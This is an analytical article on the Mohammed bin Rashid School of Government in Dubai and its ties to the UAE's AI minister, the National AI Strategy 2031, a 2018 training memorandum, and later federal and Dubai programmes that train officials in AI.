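# The Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government and the UAE's National AI Strategy

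## The school, the minister and the 2031 strategy

The Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government (MBRSG) is a public policy school in Dubai, one of the seven emirates of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It trains officials, awards master's degrees and studies how governments work, including how they use artificial intelligence (AI). The UAE has had a Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, Omar Sultan Al Olama, since October 2017. Its national plan, the UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031, aims to make the country a world leader in AI by that year. Although the three have interests in common, the school is part of the Government of Dubai, while the minister and the plan are federal.

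### The school and who governs it

The school opened in 2005 as the Dubai School of Government. Its patron is Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, Ruler of Dubai and Prime Minister of the UAE. The school describes itself on its recruitment page as the Arab world's first research and teaching institution for governance and public policy. *Dubai Decrees*, a catalogue by the translation firm Communication Legal Translation, includes a 2005 Dubai decree "Establishing Dubai College for Government Administration". The college is probably the same institution under another English name, which would make this the school's founding decree.

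The later legal record is clearer, and all of it comes from Dubai:

- In 2012 Sheikh Mohammed issued Law No. 3, which governs the school.
- In June 2013 his son Sheikh Hamdan, Crown Prince of Dubai and chairman of its Executive Council (the body that directs the emirate's government), gave the school its present name. Emirates 24/7's *Hamdan renames DSG after Mohammed* (2013) carried the news on 30 June. In the school's own notice, *Dubai School of Government Renamed after Sheikh Mohammed*, Sheikh Hamdan predicted that it would support government work across the UAE and the Arab region, and not only in Dubai.
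- In 2016 the Executive Council approved a new organisational structure for the school, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves organisational structure* (2016).
- In 2020 Sheikh Mohammed, as Ruler of Dubai, dissolved the Dubai Institute for Human Resource Development and transferred its assets and budget to the school. A second law of that year replaced the article of the 2012 law that covers some of the school's mandates. Gulf News' *Mohammed bin Rashid issues new legislations to enhance efficiency of Dubai entities* describes both laws.

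The school offers master's degrees in public administration, public policy and innovation management, as well as an executive master's in public administration. Its twelfth master's cohort had 75 graduates from 27 public and private bodies, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mansoor bin Mohammed attends graduation of 12th Masters cohort*, a report on the school's twentieth anniversary.

Most of the school's participants take short executive education courses for working officials and managers rather than degrees. At the anniversary, the school reported a total of more than 30,000 participants across all programmes. They included 2,203 government leaders from 42 federal and local bodies in the UAE, who took courses designed with their employers, and 1,128 leaders from abroad. These self-reported figures count attendance and do not measure what participants learned or did afterwards.

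Changes in the board of trustees' membership bear on the school's federal ties. Anwar Gargash, then the federal Minister of State for Foreign Affairs, chaired the board that took office under the 2012 law. *Dubai School of Government Holds First Meeting of New Board of Trustees* lists the federal ministers of foreign trade, economy and education among its members. Even then, Sheikh Hamdan made the appointments through Dubai's Executive Council.

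The present board dates from a decision of June 2024. Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed issues decision on Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government* (2024) sets out its membership:

- the Director-General of the Dubai Government Human Resources Department, as chairman
- representatives of the Executive Council's General Secretariat and of the Dubai Digital Authority
- three named individuals: Tayeb Kamali, Raja Al Mazrouei and Yasar Jarrar
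- the school's chief executive.

The decision reserves no seat for a federal ministry or for the federal office that deals with AI, and Al Olama is not a member. In January 2026 the school's chairman was Abdulla Ali bin Zayed Al Falasi, who also headed the human resources department for Dubai's government, many of whose staff train at the school. Ali bin Sebaa Al Marri was executive president. Both spoke at the event covered in the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government organises 'AI-Powered Leadership Forum'*.

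### Federal and emirate levels

The UAE has a federal government, whose Cabinet and ministries make policy for the whole country, and each of the seven emirates also has its own government. Sheikh Mohammed holds office at both levels. He was acting as Ruler of Dubai when he issued the school's law, and as Prime Minister when he chaired the Cabinet meeting that adopted the AI strategy. His name on the school is therefore not evidence that it has a federal role.

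The school holds a licence from the UAE Ministry of Education and describes itself as "part of the Dubai Government". The two are compatible under the federal higher education law, UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law of 2025* (2025). Under this law, a federal ministry issues the licence, and an institution counts as public if the state, any emirate or one of their bodies owns it.

In practice the school works with both Dubai and federal bodies. Its undated *Fact Sheet* lists the clients for whom it has designed courses. Most are Dubai bodies, such as the municipality, the courts and the electricity and water authority, but the list also includes the federal ministries of climate change and of human resources and two departments of the emirate of Ajman. The school names the federal Prime Minister Office among its "program and knowledge partners", along with the Dubai Future Foundation,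 a Dubai government body that funds and promotes new technology. It does not name the minister for AI or his office.

### The minister's offices

Al Olama is a federal minister who also holds senior posts in Dubai. His official biography, the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, calls him the world's first minister for AI. In July 2020 the government added the digital economy and remote work applications to his brief. Since 2023 he has also been Director General of the Prime Minister's Office at the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs. He still held his full ministerial title when he addressed a United Nations dialogue on AI in July 2026 (Combs, 2026, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*).

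At the emirate level, he is a trustee and deputy managing director of the Dubai Future Foundation. He also chairs the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy and is vice chairman of a Dubai committee on future technology. The biography lists a seat on the advisory board of MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, but no post at the school.

Two of Al Olama's offices, the Prime Minister's Office and the Dubai Future Foundation, match names on the school's partner list. This is weak evidence of a working relationship, because the list does not show what the partners did together. The fact sheet is also undated, so the partnership with the Prime Minister's Office may predate his appointment there.

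### From the 2017 launch to Cabinet adoption

Sheikh Mohammed announced the first UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in October 2017 as part of UAE Centennial 2071, a plan to make the UAE the best country in the world by that year. *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017) focuses mainly on better government performance. It sets out plans to use AI in transport, health care, space, water, education and other fields, and puts the possible saving in government costs at 50%, through less paperwork and simpler transactions. Sheikh Mohammed also said the country would need qualified Emiratis who knew AI well.

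The government presented key elements of the plan in February 2018 at the World Government Summit, an annual meeting in Dubai. In March the Cabinet formed a council to oversee the integration of AI, according to Lexis Middle East's *The UAE at the Forefront of the National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031*. Dubai Protocol's *UAE Cabinet adopts National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2031* reported on 21 April 2019 that the Cabinet had adopted the strategy at a meeting in Abu Dhabi.

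The full English text, UAE Government's *UAE National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2031*, has no publication date. It mentions courses starting in the last quarter of 2018 and treats the 2019 summit as still to come. Most of the drafting therefore seems to belong to 2018, some months before the Cabinet's decision. Al Olama signed the foreword. The eight objectives are:

1. Build a reputation as a destination for AI, with a "UAI" brand and a seal of approval for AI companies.
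2. Make priority sectors more competitive by deploying AI in them. The first five are energy, logistics, tourism, health care and cybersecurity.
3. Develop a supportive environment for AI businesses, through a network of experts, help for start-ups and incentives for foreign firms.
4. Adopt AI in government services.
5. Attract and train people for the jobs that AI will make possible. This objective includes a plan to train officials.
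6. Bring leading researchers to work with industry.
7. Provide the data and infrastructure that a test bed for AI needs.
8. Ensure strong governance and effective regulation.

The AED 335 billion (about $91 billion) in extra growth often cited with the strategy is an upper limit on what automation could yield. The total, equal to a 26% increase, comes from adding up how much output each industry could gain if it automated everything that the technology of the time allowed. It is not a forecast of what the eight objectives will deliver, though the law firm Morgan Lewis, for example, calls it an economic target.

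### Who was to carry it out

The strategy divided the work between two federal bodies. The first was the minister's office, the AI Office, which was to "help broker new partnerships, particularly in education and governance". It would help other ministries use AI in their projects and policies, and would train people in AI. The strategy also gave it direct tasks, including surveying the country's research capacity and creating an open digital library of AI research in English and Arabic. The office had already paid for research on an algorithm to detect tuberculosis in X-rays.

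The second body, the UAE Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council, was to oversee implementation in all seven emirates, identify where government could use AI, and review national approaches to data management, ethics and cybersecurity. Its members represent every emirate, at federal and local level. Al Olama's biography names him as its chairman, so he has led both the office that brokers partnerships and the council that checks progress.

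The council's official English name varies. The overseer is the "Emirates Council for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Transactions" in *Mohammed bin Rashid*, Dubai Media Incorporated's notice of the Cabinet's decision. The role is the same, and these are probably two translations of one name, though neither document links them.

The strategy's published English text does not name the school. The closest match is the Mohammed bin Rashid Innovation Fund, a separate body with AED 2 billion to support local innovators. The omission is not strong evidence against a role for the school, because the text does not name any other UAE university or training institute either. It mentions "educational institutions" only as a group, among the partners that the government expected to help. The strategy therefore assigns the school no task, and evidence of a role has to come from other sources, beginning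 with a 2018 memorandum of understanding between the minister and the school (a signed statement of intent to cooperate, usually without binding duties).

### The Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data

The arrangement for carrying out the strategy changed in 2026. In April the government renamed its Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government*. On 14 June Sheikh Mohammed announced a new Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which reports directly to the Cabinet. Al Olama leads it while remaining minister. Ata (2026), in *UAE creates Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data*, listed the three bodies whose responsibilities it combines:

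- the AI Office
- the Information and Digital Government Sector of the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority, the federal telecoms regulator
- the Emirates Data Office.

The three were not equally established. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) notes that the Emirates Data Office had never become fully operational, and that the telecoms regulator still exists but without its digital government functions. The firm also expected the Federal Authority to fill a long-standing gap in data protection. The UAE's 2021 personal data law still lacked the regulations needed to apply it, and no regulator had a clear duty to enforce it against private companies. In mid-June 2026 it was uncertain whether the Federal Authority would do so.

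The Federal Authority's remit is much wider than the AI Office's role in the 2031 strategy. It is to propose legislation and national policy on AI and data, set standards for federal bodies and check that they comply, run government data platforms, and design digital services. It also coordinates the government's adoption of agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction. Ata adds a duty to align federal and local entities, which gives the Federal Authority a reason to deal with Dubai's institutions, though not necessarily with the school.

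Two of its duties are more relevant to the school. According to Global Government Forum's *UAE creates dedicated artificial intelligence and data authority* (2026), the Federal Authority is to oversee the national AI strategy, which the 2019 arrangements assigned to the Artificial Intelligence and Blockchain Council. The council was not among the merged bodies, and the June announcement did not explain how the two would share the work. The Federal Authority is also to build national capabilities in AI through research, development and technical advice. The school already publishes research on government and sells it training and advice, so the Federal Authority could become a client, a partner or a competitor. Neither Ata nor Global Government Forum mentions the school in coverage of the merger.

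## The 2018 agreement between the minister and the school

The most direct tie on record between the school and the minister is a 2018 memorandum of understanding. Al Olama signed it with Ali bin Sebaa Al Marri, the school's executive president, on 18 June, according to OpenGov Asia. The "UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence" mentioned in the announcement is the 2017 plan, because the Cabinet had not yet adopted the 2031 strategy.

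### Terms of the memorandum

All public information about the terms appears to come from a single announcement. MENA Herald carried the fullest version, OpenGov Asia summarised it, and Gulf News attributed its shorter version to a press release. Because all three reports draw on the same text, they do not independently confirm the terms. Neither the minister's office nor the school appears to have published the memorandum. Its duration, any budget and any duties it placed on either side are unknown.

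According to the announcement, the minister and the school would cooperate to "empower young Emiratis" and prepare a generation of leaders who could use AI in government work, through training, courses and workshops. Al Olama linked this to the UAE's standing as a global hub for AI. Al Marri spoke of helping young Emiratis turn their ideas into working practices. The announcement includes no target number of trainees and no date for the training.

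The agreement's only specific commitment was that the school would offer an executive education programme called "Governance of Artificial Intelligence" to leaders and government decision-makers. This does not fit well with the stated aims, since few people in such posts are at the start of their careers. The memorandum was officially part of the UAE AI Summer Camp, which was meant mainly for students, and the most likely explanation is that the announcement reused the camp's language.

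### The AI Summer Camp

The AI Office's camp ran from 1 July to the end of August 2018, opening less than two weeks after the signing. Gulf News' *First-ever UAE AI summer camp to begin on July 1* described a free programme of talks and workshops, mostly for high school and university students but also for government executives. In the first phase, the AI Office worked with private companies at Emirates Towers in Dubai. In the second, it was to work with government bodies at several places in the country. Speakers came from IBM, Microsoft, SAP and the ride-hailing company Careem, among others.

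The camp was a federal initiative, but its contact email address was at the Dubai Future Foundation, where Al Olama also held a senior post. The school's course would fit most naturally into the second phase. Gulf News mentions the memorandum alongside the camp but does not list the course among the camp's sessions.

All the camp's sessions filled within 24 hours, and more than 2,200 students had registered by the launch, according to Ryan in *The UAE will save billions thanks to artificial intelligence, says AI minister*. The National's *UAE Artificial Intelligence camp hosts more than 600 Emiratis* reports that the camp had hosted more than 600 Emirati pupils and university students after a month, and that officials expected more than 5,000 people to take part directly or through partner programmes.

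The 2031 strategy later reported that over 5,000 residents had been trained. It does not separate camp attendees from those in a partner's programme, so it is unclear whether the total includes the school's participants.

The camp was still running in 2026, when Middle East AI News' *Eighth UAE AI Camp opens next week* put attendance at the first seven editions at more than 34,000.

### The course

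According to the school's listing, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the course was to run in English from 29 to 31 October 2018 and cost AED 11,500 (about $3,100). It was for chief executives, advisers, and senior executives up to two levels below the chief executive. The camp was free and had closed two months earlier.

The listing sets four learning objectives:

1. Examine how AI is developing, globally and in the region.
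2. Understand the ethics and politics of developing and using AI in the Middle East and North Africa.
3. Learn a framework and a set of tools for governing AI, which the school took to include policymaking, management, funding and evaluation.
4. Identify strategies for shaping AI policy in different sectors, from education and health care to finance and defence.

The course used lectures, class discussions and "collective intelligence exercises", a term the listing does not explain. Participants could bring cases from their own work to the discussions. The June announcement described similar content but put more emphasis on the benefits of AI in fields such as transport, agriculture and banking. It also promised that the course would encourage scientific research, but the listing includes no research component.

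Fadi Salem, the school's director of research, was one of the lecturers. He said afterwards that the course had covered the economic, social, ethical and technical sides of AI, possible future laws and policies on its use in government, and ways for government bodies to coordinate their AI platforms.

### Nicolas Miailhe and The Future Society

The announcement named Nicolas Miailhe as the course's teacher and described him as co-founder and president of "The Future Society at Harvard Kennedy School of Government". The evidence does not indicate that Harvard was involved, although the description could suggest it.

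The Future Society is an AI governance think tank. Miailhe co-founded it in 2014 and developed it at Harvard Kennedy School before it became an independent non-profit, according to SNF Nostos' *Nicolas Miailhe*. It is not clear when it left the school, but in February 2018 it still described itself as based there. Miailhe was also a senior visiting research fellow in Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, and the programme's undated page, *Nicolas Miailhe*, now lists him as a past fellow. These links did not make the course a Harvard course.

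The school was more careful on its own website. MBRSG's *Nicolas Miailhe* calls him "Program Director", presents The Future Society without the Harvard label, and lists the Harvard fellowship separately, alongside his teaching at Sciences Po in Paris and a fellowship at IE Business School in Madrid. It does not name the programme he directed, which was most likely the AI governance course. He led The Future Society until December 2023 and now heads PRISM Eval, a Paris company that evaluates AI models, according to Foresight Institute's *Nicolas Miailhe*.

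Miailhe's connection with the minister matters more here than his connection with Harvard. On 10 February 2018, four months before the memorandum, Al Olama's first Global Governance of AI Roundtable brought almost 100 experts to Dubai for a day. The Future Society helped to organise it, according to its *UAE Hosts World's First International Forum on Global Governance of AI* (2018). Miailhe said then that the roundtable had used "collective intelligence methodologies", and the school's course listing uses similar wording. The minister's office may therefore have introduced Miailhe to the school, and he probably brought part of the course design with him, though no source records who chose him.

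### Why the strategy gave priority to officials

Objective 5 of the 2031 strategy, on people and skills, bases the case for training officials on where Emiratis work. About 70% of employed Emiratis were in the public sector. Automation might affect almost 300,000 jobs in government and in administrative and support work, around 125,000 of them held by UAE nationals. In a 2016 survey, 54% of Emirati workers named administration as their ideal future role, but the strategy warned that this role might not exist by then.

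These estimates cover all jobs that automation might change, not only those that would disappear. The strategy includes a caution that researchers usually use US job descriptions to judge what machines can take over, while work in the UAE is often organised differently. The 70% figure does not depend on that method and is enough by itself to explain why the government started with its own staff.

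From the last quarter of 2018, the AI Office was to offer advanced courses to government employees who would become the AI experts, or "ambassadors", in their own organisations. Each would complete a final project related to their current job. The government also wanted all its senior leaders, at director-general, ministerial and senior ministerial level, to be trained in AI, but the strategy sets no deadline for this and does not specify how much training would count. More junior staff would receive training as the need arose.

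The school's course partly matched this plan. Its October dates fell in the right quarter and it was for senior people, but no final project appears in its listing, and three days is short for training an organisation's AI expert. The course was closer to the plan for senior leaders, but an executive two levels below a chief executive would normally rank below the leaders the 100% goal covers.

The final project was part of a different course, which the government's National AI Programme ran with Kellogg College, Oxford. Emirates 24/7 reported that 94 Emiratis graduated from it after completing projects on adopting AI in strategic sectors. According to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends part of Artificial Intelligence program* (2018), the government's training with Oxford was under way on 16 May 2018. Al Olama signed the memorandum with the school a month later. The AI Office therefore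 already had another partner for its more demanding training when it turned to the school.

It is uncertain how much of the overall plan the government carried out. A federal AI programme has since graduated more than 370 professionals, according to Gulf News' *Mohammed bin Rashid honour AI graduates in UAE*, but there is no published figure for the share of senior leaders who have had training.

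### What the school delivered

The school ran the course at least once. A press release on Zawya, dated only 2018, reports that a first batch of 17 participants graduated. It says the school ran the programme "in partnership with" the AI Office, whereas in the June announcement the school alone offered the course. Al Olama and Al Marri both gave statements for the occasion.

The release lists 12 of the participants' employers. Seven are Dubai government bodies, including the courts, the customs service, the Roads and Transport Authority and the Executive Council. Two are federal: the Ministry of Defence and the Federal Competitiveness and Statistics Authority. The other three are a food regulator, a media company and a bank, all from Abu Dhabi. The list ends in "etc.", so the full split is unknown. Judging by the named employers, the course reached mostly Dubai staff, the school's usual clients,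 even though the school ran it with a federal office. None of the named employers is from abroad, although the listing had described international cohorts that included scientists and elected representatives.

The June announcement also included a much larger figure, a total attendance of more than 5,500 senior officials at the school's executive courses in the UAE and the wider Arab world. This figure covers all of the executive courses, so it does not show how many people studied AI governance.

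The October dates may not belong to the first batch. If they do, there is evidence of only one run. If the 17 graduated earlier in the year, October would have been a repeat, but there is no report that it took place. "First batch" implies that the school planned others, but no public record of a second has been found. Total enrolment is unknown, and so is who paid the fees. No published evaluation covers how participants used the training after they returned to work.

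There is no sign of a renewal either. MBRSG's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics in the Age of Generative AI* lists a May 2024 course on AI ethics that the school and the minister's office worked on together. The course is evidence of continued contact, but no known document connects it to the 2018 memorandum.

### Partnership or publicity

The main evidence for a working partnership is that the memorandum of understanding led within about six months to a course with participants, a named lecturer from the school's staff and an acknowledged role for the AI Office. Many such memoranda produce nothing that an outsider can see. The choice of Miailhe also suggests that the minister's contacts helped to shape the teaching. The AI Office's contribution is less clear. It could have paid for places, recruited participants, helped with the syllabus or only lent its name.

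The timing and wording of the announcement support the view that the memorandum was for publicity. The minister and the school announced it just before the camp opened, as part of the camp, in language that suited students better than executives. Al Olama also regularly endorsed other institutions' courses in 2018. He signed a similar training memorandum with the Oxford Centre for Future Design, as Zawya reported, and in October he publicly praised 75 graduates of an AI course that the Higher Colleges of Technology, a UAE institution, had developed with the software company Oracle (Jamshaid, 2018).

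The course's small size also supports the second reading. Seventeen people is a normal class for executive education, but very few compared with 125,000 Emirati jobs or the thousands whom the government counted as trained through the camp. The course was probably a genuine joint project, but the memorandum seems to have done little more than announce it. Calling the arrangement a standing partnership would require evidence of further batches or of continuing duties in the unpublished text.

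## Who trains officials in AI

The school's 2018 course on AI governance has only one confirmed class, of 17 people. Since then, the federal government has set out to train tens of thousands of its employees in AI. Its named partners are a British university, an AI university in Abu Dhabi and a group of companies, mostly in technology. Meanwhile, the school has built up its own AI courses, mainly fee-charging courses for officials and courses for civil servants across the Arab world. It worked with the AI Office on one course, for people who assess the ethics of AI systems.

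### The AI Office's programmes

The AI Office launched its Federal Artificial Intelligence Programme in 2019 and ran it with the University of Birmingham Dubai. By June 2025 it had trained over 370 people from more than 100 organisations, according to Global Government Forum's *United Arab Emirates launches training programme for chief AI officers* (2025). That is about 60 people a year. The programme is mainly for government officials, but private-sector employees and other UAE residents can also take part. Wählisch, Mehdi and Rajpoot's *Building AI proficiencies for leaders* names Nigel Mehdi as the university's director for the programme.

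In June 2025 the programme added a two-week course for chief AI officers, who lead AI work in their federal agencies. The AI Office chose the officers for their competence in new technology, after Cabinet approval. The course covers governance models, ethics and regulation, with cases from health care, energy and cybersecurity. Much of this overlaps with the school's 2018 course, but the AI Office used another provider. It is not known whether it considered the school.

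The sixth cohort of the federal programme graduated in May 2026 at a government retreat on agentic AI, where Al Olama gave a keynote, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat*. The Federal Authority has since absorbed the AI Office and would presumably run any seventh cohort.

The AI Office's website has also advertised courses that Microsoft has taught to government employees since April 2025. UAE Government's *1 Million AI Talents* (2025) sets out four tracks:

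- **AI for Everyone:** one three-hour morning for any government employee, on the basics of AI and Microsoft's Copilot assistant
- **AI for Champions:** three days for subject experts who link beginners with technical teams
- **AI Academy:** ten days for executives, although the sessions on AI engineering and programming tools look better suited to software developers
- **Leader's Academy:** four hours for government leaders.

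The name refers to Sheikh Hamdan's aim of training one million people in the UAE by 2027, not to the number of officials trained. The brochure gives no attendance figure. Ethics and governance is one of five sessions in the leaders' four-hour day, whereas the school's 2018 course spent three days on the subject. Much of the rest of the day covers Microsoft products, so the programme is closer to software training than to the school's teaching on policy.

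### The federal plan for 80,000 employees

In May 2026 the Cabinet approved the largest training programme, for 80,000 federal employees. It grew out of the federal government's target, set in April, of moving 50% of its services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* records that Sheikh Mohammed promised at the time to train all federal employees to use AI tools, so 80,000 is probably close to the whole federal workforce.

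Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* lists five training tracks, for leaders, technical staff, specialists, the general workforce and people who will train others. The government also plans a digital platform that adjusts the lessons to each employee's job and skill level.

The Cabinet presented the training as direct support for the 50% target. Under its plan, every ministry and federal body forms a team, headed by its minister or chief, to move its work to agentic AI. Each team needs staff who can choose suitable tasks, build the AI agents and supervise them. The teams set their own targets and indicators, which could make it hard to compare results across government or tell how much the training contributed.

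Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president of the UAE, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, leads its task force, according to The National. Al Olama is not named among the officials running it, though he heads the Prime Minister's Office at Al Gergawi's ministry. The Federal Authority for Government Human Resources (FAHR), chaired by Ohood Al Roumi, another minister of state, is responsible for the training. The school's recorded federal contact on AI training is with Al Olama's office, not with FAHR, which now runs most of that training.

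### The partners for the federal plan

In May 2026, Al Roumi signed an agreement with Eric Xing, president of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). The agreement made the university a "strategic knowledge partner" for the 80,000 programme. According to MBZUAI (2026), the partnership covers every level of the workforce and includes executive courses for senior government leaders. Participants practise building and managing AI agents and study how to adopt AI responsibly.

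This agreement is the clearest evidence that the federal government has chosen another institution to train senior officials, whose executive education is the school's main business. There is no published reason for the choice. MBZUAI specialises in AI and the school teaches public administration, which may be enough to explain it, since officials in the programme build software.

FAHR's course for trainers began in September 2026. It is for 1,000 Emiratis from 50 federal bodies, in four cohorts of 250, each receiving 60 hours of training over three months. It covers technical skills, teaching skills and practical projects. If these trainers had to teach the whole workforce alone, each would have about 80 colleagues to reach. If the cohorts follow one another without a break, the last would finish in about September 2027, about seven months before the two-year deadline for the 50% target.

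The school is not among the partners in FAHR's *Launch of the First Cohort of the Train-the-Trainer Programme for Agentic AI* (2026). The notice names seven:

- MBZUAI
- Microsoft and Google
- Inception and Presight, two technology companies
- the Society for Human Resource Management
- "A Political", most likely Apolitical, a company that runs online courses for public servants.

In November, the government named more partners for the wider programme. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) lists Etisalat, Inception42, Presight, ai71, Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Accenture. They are to provide training programmes, labs and workshops. The school's absence from the list means little, because all nine partners are companies.

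FAHR's list is better evidence because it includes a university and a professional society, but it is not proof. FAHR introduces its partners with the word "including", and the Cabinet referred to "leading national universities", so there may be others. The first 250 trainers attended an opening workshop, but neither FAHR nor Ata reports how many of the 80,000 have completed any training.

### The school's leadership diplomas

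The school's closest equivalent to the federal courses for leaders is its executive diploma in AI-driven leadership. MBRSG's *AI-Driven Leadership* (2025) lists dates of 29 October to 4 December 2025 and a price of AED 11,000 (about $3,000). The diploma was in Arabic and open to any government employee in the UAE or the Arab world. The open listing and per-person fee suggest the school did not design it for a single client.

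Participants attended partly in person and partly online. They studied leadership, open data and the use of machine learning in government, and each designed a "smart agent" to help with their own daily work, according to MBRSG (2026). The 2031 strategy had called for a job-related project of this kind, and the listing for the 2018 course did not include one. The school celebrated the graduates at its January 2026 forum but did not publish how many there were or who employed them. Its notice mentions work with an unnamed partner institution and does not mention the AI Office.

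A similar diploma ran from 8 June to 21 July 2026, at AED 14,000 (about $3,800). It was for a narrower group made up of directors of government services, directors of customer service, and staff in line to replace them. MBRSG's *AI-Enabled Leadership* (2026) calls this the sixth cohort. The description still discusses misconceptions about "digital leadership", so the count may include classes from before the school added AI to the course. Either way, the school has repeated this diploma more often than any of its other AI courses on record.

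The school has also launched a master's degree in innovation management and AI governance. In HiDubai Focus' *MBRSG Launches First AI Governance Master's Programme for Public Sector Leaders*, Al Marri says the degree directly supports the 2031 strategy. This is the school's own description of the degree's purpose, and does not show that the federal government asked for it.

### The AI ethics assessor courses

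The school's most recent documented work with the AI Office is a course on AI ethics. The school teaches it with the standards arm of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), an international professional body. Participants learn to check AI systems against IEEE's criteria for transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias.

MBRSG (2023) reports that the course's first batch, in May 2023, had 25 people from 12 public and private bodies in the UAE. It credits Digital Dubai, the emirate's digital government body, with contributing, and does not mention the AI Office. The school and IEEE signed a memorandum of understanding in June 2023. The AI Office had become a partner by May 2024, and MBRSG lists the May 2025 course as the third batch.

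The 2025 course lasted five days and cost AED 14,680 ($4,000). It began with the ethical problems of AI and then covered IEEE's framework, followed by two days of workshops on the criteria and a day on chatbots and other generative AI. Participants who pass the exam, held on a separate date, earn IEEE's assessor qualification. Completing the course is a condition for joining IEEE's network of assessors. The course was open to government and private employees, from compliance officers to data scientists.

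What the AI Office contributed is unclear. MBRSG (2025) says that the school developed the programme "in collaboration with" the office, and the brochure calls the office a partner, but neither describes its work. None of the four instructors in the brochure has a stated post there:

- Allison Fisher, whose company works with IEEE
- Gerlinde Weger, who helped to develop IEEE's certification
- Fadi Salem, from the school
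- Akmaral Orazaly, who led the development of Dubai's AI ethics toolkit and contributed to federal guidelines.

The launch notice quotes Al Marri and an IEEE director, but not Al Olama. The school advertised the office's support for the course, but there is no evidence that the office taught it, paid for it or filled places on it.

The school has since taken the subject further into the private sector with a version for finance, MBRSG's *Certified Artificial Intelligence Ethics Assurance in Financial Ecosystems* (2025), which used the academy of Dubai's international financial centre and cost the same. Al Bayan's *«محمد بن راشد للإدارة الحكومية» تطلق برامج بحثية وتدريبية بشراكات دولية* (2026) reports that the school announced more assessor courses with IEEE in November 2026, and does not mention the Federal Authority.

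### The free course for Arab governments

The school hopes to reach 25 million public employees in 22 Arab countries with a free online course. That target is more than 800 times the attendance the school reported for its first twenty years.

The school announced the course in February 2026 at the World Governments Summit. The University of Oxford's Saïd Business School developed it with UNESCO. The course consists of about 12 hours of self-paced video lessons in Arabic (MBRSG, 2026). The lessons cover data governance, law, cybersecurity, ethics and the design of public services, and require no technical background. UNESCO funds the course, so it is free for accepted participants.

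Oxford's experts teach the course. The school hosts registration through its research centre, which also leads the UNESCO alliance involved in the course. The school's name appears on the certificate, which Saïd Business School issues. The school's role is therefore mainly to bring the partners together and find participants.

The target of training 25 million Arab employees appears in Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد للإدارة" تطلق برنامجاً لتأهيل 25 مليون موظف عربي* (2026), but not in the February notice. Al Bayan reported on 19 November that registration for the Arabic version had opened, though the school had already described registration as open in February. It is not clear whether anyone took the course in between. Recorded lessons can in principle serve any number of people, but neither notice includes an enrolment figure or a date for reaching the target.

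### Dubai's own programmes

Because the school belongs to the Government of Dubai, it might seem more likely to have a role in the emirate's training than in federal training. Dubai's main programme, AI+, is for 50,000 government employees. Digital Dubai runs it with the Dubai Government Human Resources Department and the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence, which is part of the Dubai Future Foundation. Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai Launches ‘AI+’ to Build an AI-Ready Government Workforce* describes separate tracks for leaders, chief AI officers, owners of products and services, managers and other employees. The track for other employees teaches them to automate tasks with AI agents.

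The announcement does not name the school, which is surprising because it quotes Al Falasi, who heads the human resources department and chairs the school's board. His department's second programme prepares 30 officials from 21 Dubai bodies over eight months to manage staff in the age of AI. Dubai Media Office's *DGHR launches ‘Government Chief Talent Officer Program’* mentions more than 20 outside speakers and specialists but does not name the school either.

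Al Bayan's *«دبي الرقمية» تستشرف مستقبل الموارد البشرية الحكومية* (2026) covered an October 2026 workshop on agentic and generative AI for Dubai's human resources directors. Dubai Chambers offers private companies agentic AI training through its own academy, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Chambers launches Agentic AI training for 14,000+ member companies*. The school has no announced role in any of these programmes, though its staff may teach on some of them without credit.

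### Which audiences the school serves

The table compares the main federal programmes with the school's. "Not stated" means the announcements and listings cited above do not give the detail.

| Programme | Sponsor | Teachers | Audience | Length | Size | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal AI Programme | AI Office | University of Birmingham Dubai | Mainly officials | Two weeks for chief AI officers; otherwise not stated | Over 370 by June 2025 | Not stated |
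| 1 Million AI Talents, government tracks | AI Office | Microsoft | Government employees | 3 hours to 10 days | Not stated | Not stated |
| Federal agentic AI programme | Cabinet, through FAHR | MBZUAI and technology companies | Federal employees at all levels | Not stated | Target of 80,000 | Not stated |
| Course for trainers | FAHR | FAHR's seven named partners | Emirati federal staff | 60 hours over three months | Target of 1,000; first cohort of 250 | Not stated |
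| AI-Driven Leadership diploma (2025) | The school, with a fee | Not stated | Officials in the UAE and Arab world | Five weeks | Not stated | Executive diploma |
| AI ethics assessor course (2025) | The school and IEEE, with the AI Office; fee | IEEE specialists, Salem and Orazaly | Public and private employees | Five days and an exam | Not stated; 25 in the 2023 batch | IEEE certificate |
| Free Arabic online course | UNESCO | Saïd Business School | Arab public employees | About 12 hours | Target of 25 million | Digital certificate from Saïd Business School |

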